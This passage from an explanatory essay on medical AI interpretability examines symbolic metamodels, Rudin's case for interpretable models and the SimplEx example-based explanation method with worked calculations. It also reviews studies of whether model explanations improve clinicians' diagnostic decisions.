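g = w₁G₁(weighted sum 1) + w₂G₂(weighted sum 2) + …

The program fits the first term to the black box's predictions, then fits each new term to the remaining error and readjusts the earlier ones. It stops when the match is close enough. For each term, it tries five settings of the four whole numbers. Together, these settings cover most familiar functions.

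They tested it on five standard non-medical datasets, on topics such as wine quality and concrete strength. For each dataset they trained two kinds of black box on five random splits, which gave 50 equations, 48 of them with three terms or fewer. The average R² between equation and black box was above 0.95 for nine of the ten combinations of dataset and model, and 0.90 for the other.

The comparison with 55 terms makes the new method look somewhat simpler than it is, because each term now contains a weight for every feature. With ten features, three terms contain 30 weights, plus the parameters of three G-functions. The functions can also be obscure. In Crabbé and colleagues' wine example, neither of the two G-functions reduces to a familiar function, so they interpret the equation by approximating it near a single wine. This gives feature weights much like LIME's, along with some interactions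 that LIME would miss. They acknowledge that some practitioners are unlikely to find such functions interpretable. A later paper, *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023), builds its metamodels from simpler functions.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes explaining black boxes in medicine. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that the practice perpetuates bad habits and could do catastrophic harm, and that researchers should design models that people can read from the start. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Garouani (2025) renews the case against black boxes in *Investigating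 the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, arguing that models combining neural networks with symbolic knowledge could replace them in several fields.

This argument is especially strong against metamodels. If the equation predicts as well as the network, the hospital could replace the network with it. Otherwise, the doctor is reading an equation that differs from the model making the predictions.

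Neither of the group's two metamodel papers cites Rudin, but Crabbé and colleagues do accept that designing transparent models is one option. They chose to explain existing models instead because machine learning already predicts medical risk more accurately than the models doctors use, and doctors will not adopt what they cannot understand. On this view, an imperfect explanation will benefit patients if it gets a better model into use.

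The reply depends on the black box being much more accurate than any readable model, and the group's results on that are mixed. In the symbolic pursuit experiments, the equations predicted the true outcomes almost as well as the black boxes, with an R² within 0.03 of the black box's in nine of the ten combinations. This supports Rudin, although some of those black boxes were weak and so easy to match.

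The breast cancer results are more relevant to the dispute. Ibrahim also fitted a Cox model, a survival equation doctors have used for decades, to the same English patients used to train Adjutorium. On the American patients, the Cox model scored 0.778 for death from any cause within ten years, against Adjutorium's 0.790. For death from breast cancer, the scores were 0.773 and 0.800. Much of Adjutorium's advantage over PREDICT on death from any cause therefore came from better data rather than the black box. Rudin could reasonably call the remaining gap small, and the group could answer that even a small gap affects many patients.

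### Discovering equations directly from data

One of the 2019 reviewers asked why the method had to start from a trained model when it could learn from the raw data. Much of the group's later work does learn from raw data. The van der Schaar Lab describes a series of methods for finding differential equations, which state how fast something changes. The simplest one for a drug is dC/dt = −kC, where C is the drug's concentration in the blood. Under this equation, the body removes a fixed fraction of the remaining drug every hour.

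Differential equations are hard to learn from blood tests because the tests record levels, not rates of change, and rates estimated from a few noisy tests are unreliable. D-CODE, from 2022, can score a candidate equation without estimating the rates. A 2024 method uses a differential equation to predict how patients respond to treatment over time, a task for which researchers usually use neural networks.

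D3, also from 2024, uses a large language model to propose an equation for how a drug behaves in the body, check it against data and revise it. The language model can also suggest new features to add. The group tested D3 on warfarin, a blood thinner, and reports that it found a new, plausible equation that fits the data well. They see potential for more precise dosing, but a good fit does not show that patients would receive better doses.

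Datasets of this kind can be tiny. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which also uses a language model to search for equations, describes a public warfarin dataset of 32 patients who each took a single dose. It holds 251 measurements, of which 15%, or about 38, are set aside for testing. A program that tries many equations could fit so few points by luck. *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data* (2026), which cites D3, addresses small groups of patients with only aggregate data.

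The search for an equation has become quick. *APOD* (2026) ran the same discovery procedure with seven language models on ten drug datasets and five tumour datasets. On the simplest drug problem, a typical run with Claude Opus 4.5 took about three minutes, and none of its candidate equations failed. With GPT-OSS 20B, a small model that runs on a local computer, 88% failed.

An equation learned this way is itself the model, as Rudin recommends, so there is no black box behind it to misrepresent. The language model that proposes the equation is a black box, but a doctor does not have to trust its reasoning because anyone can test the equation on new measurements.

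A symbolic metamodel works only where a readable equation exists. Drug levels are a promising case because pharmacologists already describe them with equations. A cancer patient's survival may depend on too many things for a readable equation to capture. The van der Schaar Lab says that some relationships may have no concise formula. In 2024 it introduced shape arithmetic expressions, which combine formulas with curves that a person reads off a graph.

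## SimplEx: explaining a prediction by comparison with known patients

SimplEx explains a neural network's prediction for one patient by finding known patients whom the network represents in a similar way. It does not need a readable equation. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*.

The known patients make up the corpus. A doctor can choose them, and they don't have to come from the network's training data. A hospital that uses someone else's model can therefore build a corpus without seeing the training records.

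### Mixing known patients

The program runs the network on each corpus patient and on the new patient, and records their latent representations. It then searches for the weighted average of the corpus representations that comes closest to the new patient's. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1.

Suppose a network represents each patient with two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Corpus patients A and B are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new patient is at (0.7, 0.4). Every mixture of A and B lies on the line between them, and the new patient is slightly off that line. The closest point on the line is (0.65, 0.35), so A gets a weight of 65% and B gets 35%.

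The remaining distance is called the corpus residual. Here it is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. A large residual means no mixture of corpus patients represents the new patient well.

SimplEx requires the network's last layer to be linear, meaning it multiplies each latent number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the output is 0.9h₁ + 0.2h₂. A then scores 0.9 and B scores 0.2. Adding 65% of A's score to 35% of B's gives 0.655, and so does putting the mixture (0.65, 0.35) through the layer. The network's real output for the new patient is 0.71, so the explanation is off by 0.055.

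If the last layer were not linear, the two calculations could give different results. For example, if it squared h₁ and ignored h₂, A would score 1 and B would score 0. The weighted average of their scores would be 0.65, but the mixture would score 0.42. The weights that describe the latent representation would then no longer describe the prediction.

Linearity also limits the gap between the two outputs to the residual multiplied by a constant that depends on the last layer. In the example, the constant is about 0.92, so the gap is at most 0.065.

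Classifiers usually turn these scores into probabilities through a further nonlinear step, which SimplEx leaves out. If a man's explanation gives 65% of the weight to a patient who died, that does not mean his risk of dying is 65%.

A nearest-neighbour method would average the closest corpus patients, and with equal weights it would put the new patient at (0.5, 0.5) and his score at 0.55. Influence functions estimate how the prediction would change if the developer had trained the network without a particular patient, but there is no standard way to rebuild the prediction from those estimates.

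### Which features drive the match

The weights do not explain why the network represents A and the new patient similarly. For this, Crabbé and colleagues devised integrated Jacobians. The program starts from a baseline patient, whose features are the averages of the training data, and moves all his features in a straight line towards A's. At each small step it calculates how far each feature moves the latent representation. The total for feature i is

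jᵢ = (A's value − baseline value) × ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂xᵢ) dt

where g is the part of the network that turns the features x into a latent representation, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at A.

Each total is a shift. The program scores it by how far it goes in the direction from the baseline to the new patient, then multiplies the score by A's weight. Suppose the baseline patient is at (0, 0), A's PSA accounts for a shift of (1.2, 0.1), and his age accounts for (−0.2, −0.1). The two shifts add up to A's position, (1, 0). PSA then scores 0.88 and age scores −0.18. This means A's PSA makes the network represent him as more like the new patient, while his age has the opposite effect.

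If the mixture matches the new patient exactly, the scores across all features and all corpus patients add up to 1. Here they would add up to 0.92, because the match is slightly off.

These scores compare A with an average patient, and the new man's own PSA affects them only through his latent representation. A high score for PSA therefore does not mean the two men have similar PSA levels. A different baseline would also give different scores.

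Crabbé and colleagues tested the scores on images of handwritten digits, not on patients. They blackened the highest-scoring pixels in a corpus of 500 images and measured how much the residual grew. When they blackened only a few pixels, the residual grew more with SimplEx's scores than with integrated gradients, an older method that scores features by their effect on the output. When they blackened more pixels, the two methods did equally well.

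### The prostate cancer experiments

The main medical experiment used records of 240,486 men with prostate cancer from an American registry. Only about 6% had died of the disease, so the experiment used a subset of 42,000 men with a higher share of deaths. The network trained on this subset predicted the outcome correctly for 85% to 86% of the men in the test set. It represents each man with 50 numbers.

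They then drew 100 men at random from the training data as the corpus. SimplEx reproduced the latent representations of test patients and the model's outputs for them with an R² close to 1, and needed about five corpus patients per explanation. The nearest-neighbour averages were less accurate and got worse as they included more patients.

The match on outputs is less impressive than the match on latent representations. Mixing a high-risk man with a low-risk man can reproduce any score between theirs, even for someone who resembles neither. Matching the latent representation by accident is harder because the mixture has to fit 50 numbers at once.

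The next experiment tested whether large residuals could identify patients unlike those in the corpus. Crabbé and colleagues mixed 100 American patients with 100 from a British dataset, in which men were generally older and at earlier clinical stages, and explained all 200 using a corpus of American patients. The British patients tended to have larger residuals, and SimplEx identified them more reliably than the nearest-neighbour methods did. It did not separate the groups perfectly, since some of the Americans resembled British patients. In a similar test that mixed handwritten letters with digits, SimplEx did no better than nearest neighbours.

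The SimplEx paper suggests that doctors should be more sceptical of predictions with large residuals. This is sensible when the corpus is representative of the training data, because a large residual then means that the network is extrapolating. But the experiment showed only that residuals can detect unfamiliar patients. It did not show that they can detect wrong predictions.

A hospital might go further and hide predictions with large residuals. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a similar approach with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate AI predictions made their decisions worse. Withholding those predictions helped overall but left clinicians more likely to undertreat patients who needed intervention. The researchers withheld predictions they knew to be inaccurate, whereas a hospital relying on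 residuals would sometimes hide correct ones.

### Two doctors, two explanations

Crabbé and colleagues also imagine an American and a British doctor who use the same network, which was trained on American patients. Each has a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country and knows what the network predicted for those patients and what happened to them.

The network misclassified one British patient. The American doctor's explanation gave no reason to doubt the prediction, because the matched patients all had very similar features and the network had classified every one of them correctly. The British doctor did have a reason to doubt it, because the network had misclassified the most heavily weighted patient in that explanation. For a second misclassified patient, both doctors had reason to doubt the prediction, since the network had been wrong about most of the matches from each corpus.

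The first case is a good argument for using local patients. But the two cases are weak evidence that SimplEx can anticipate mistakes, because the network misclassified both patients. A useful warning must also not appear when the network is right, and we cannot estimate the rate of false alarms from these cases.

One matched patient whose outcome differs from the prediction is also weak evidence against a risk model. Even if the network correctly estimates that a group of men has an 80% risk of death, every survivor among them will count as a misclassification.

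Doctors are also unlikely to know the patients they are shown if the corpus contains 1,000. Imrie and colleagues mention building the corpus from canonical cases instead. A small set of textbook patients would be easier to recognise, but it might leave larger residuals.

### Weights that are not unique

A patient can have more than one correct explanation. Suppose corpus patient C lies halfway between A and B. A new patient who is 75% A and 25% B can also be described as 50% A and 50% C. If B survived and C died, the two explanations could give a doctor different impressions, although they reproduce the network's output equally well.

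Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no corpus patient's representation is redundant in this way. But such a corpus can have at most one more patient than there are latent numbers. For the prostate network the limit is 51, so the proof doesn't apply to the corpus of 100 patients or the corpora of 1,000.

The medical data had problems too. In some records, the cancer's grade did not match the Gleason scores that determine it. Some patients' data followed a different convention, and someone had filled in missing values without applying the rule that links the grade to the scores. Crabbé and colleagues therefore call their cancer models "only illustrative" and warn against using them in medicine. These problems limit what the matched patients can reveal about prostate cancer, but they do not affect whether SimplEx can reproduce a network's output.

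### What ten clinicians thought

They also showed one SimplEx explanation to 10 clinicians. The network predicted that a patient called Joe would die of prostate cancer. The explanation gave 66% of the weight to Bill, who had died of it, and 34% to Max, who had survived. It also showed how much each of their features contributed to the match. The clinicians then rated their agreement with five statements.

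| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values of the weights are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal weights would lose valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make two patients more or less similar | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| It is important for the clinician to choose the corpus | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| If Bill had not died of his cancer, Joe's prediction would be in doubt | 6 | 1 | 3 |

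The clearest support was for the feature scores, the part of SimplEx that its developers had tested on digits. Crabbé and colleagues write that most of the clinicians thought equal weights would hide valuable information, but only 5 of the 10 did.

Being able to choose the corpus was one of the method's main selling points, but more clinicians disagreed than agreed that it mattered. The paper's reply is that this freedom "comes at no cost", since a clinician who doesn't want it can use a sample of the training data. The case of the two doctors suggests otherwise, because the American corpus, which matched the training data, gave false reassurance about a British patient.

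This study collected opinions, like the radiologists' ranking of INVASE and competing methods. The clinicians saw one example and made no decisions with it, so the study cannot show whether SimplEx would help them notice a wrong prediction.

### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Controlled studies of other explanation methods have tested this more directly and are relevant to the "false hope" objection, but some do not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted how lung cancer patients would respond to treatment. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they saw a model's predictions with SHAP explanations, but none of them saw the predictions alone.

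Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, which is also the closest test of the idea behind SimplEx. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first without help, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations that matched parts of each image to parts of training images. For example, a sonographer might learn that a fetus looked like a 30-week fetus from the training data.

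The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with the same three steps. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, and the explanations were saliency maps.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, randomised experiment in which 101 radiologists each received 20 cases. Some worked alone and some saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older language model. Others saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

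| Participants and measure | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clinicians, average error in fetal age | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 101 radiologists, accuracy compared with no AI | – | +5.0 points | +12.2 points (step-by-step reasoning) |

In the first two studies, most of the improvement came from the predictions, and the further gain from explanations was not statistically significant. The fetal study had only ten clinicians, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

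The radiologists gained significantly from step-by-step reasoning, perhaps partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, against 75%). When Spitzer and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where GPT-4's answers and explanations were equally correct in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. However, a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness still found an advantage.

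Their own figures give little support to their conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 31% with the plain output. With the list of five diagnoses, radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time.

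Other studies support this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This drop combines the effects of the biased predictions and the explanations. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted half of the false diagnoses across all the visual and written explanations they saw. The study left example-based explanations to future work.

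*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest summary, and covers only studies with at least 30 participants. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found harm. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging.

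Greater fidelity would not necessarily solve this. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that an explanation can be faithful to a wrong model, and the user may still accept the answer. SimplEx could reproduce a mistaken prediction almost perfectly and show a doctor five convincing matches, as it did for the American doctor.

The two studies that tested example-based explanations give some grounds for this worry. In the fetal study, six clinicians did better with the explanations than with the predictions alone, and four did worse. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to do better with them, which supports asking clinicians for their opinions, at least after they have used a method on real cases. One clinician who found the explanations confusing complained that the highlighted regions "often bore no relationship to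 the test image".

*Proto-Caps* describes a model that assesses lung nodules and explains each assessment with scores for visible attributes and example images of each. When six radiologists tried it, the explanations made them more accurate when the model was right but more likely to make a wrong diagnosis when it was wrong.

SimplEx can also show whether the model was right about the matched patients, which might make a doctor more suspicious of a bad prediction than a similar-looking image would. Neither study used SimplEx or tested this effect.
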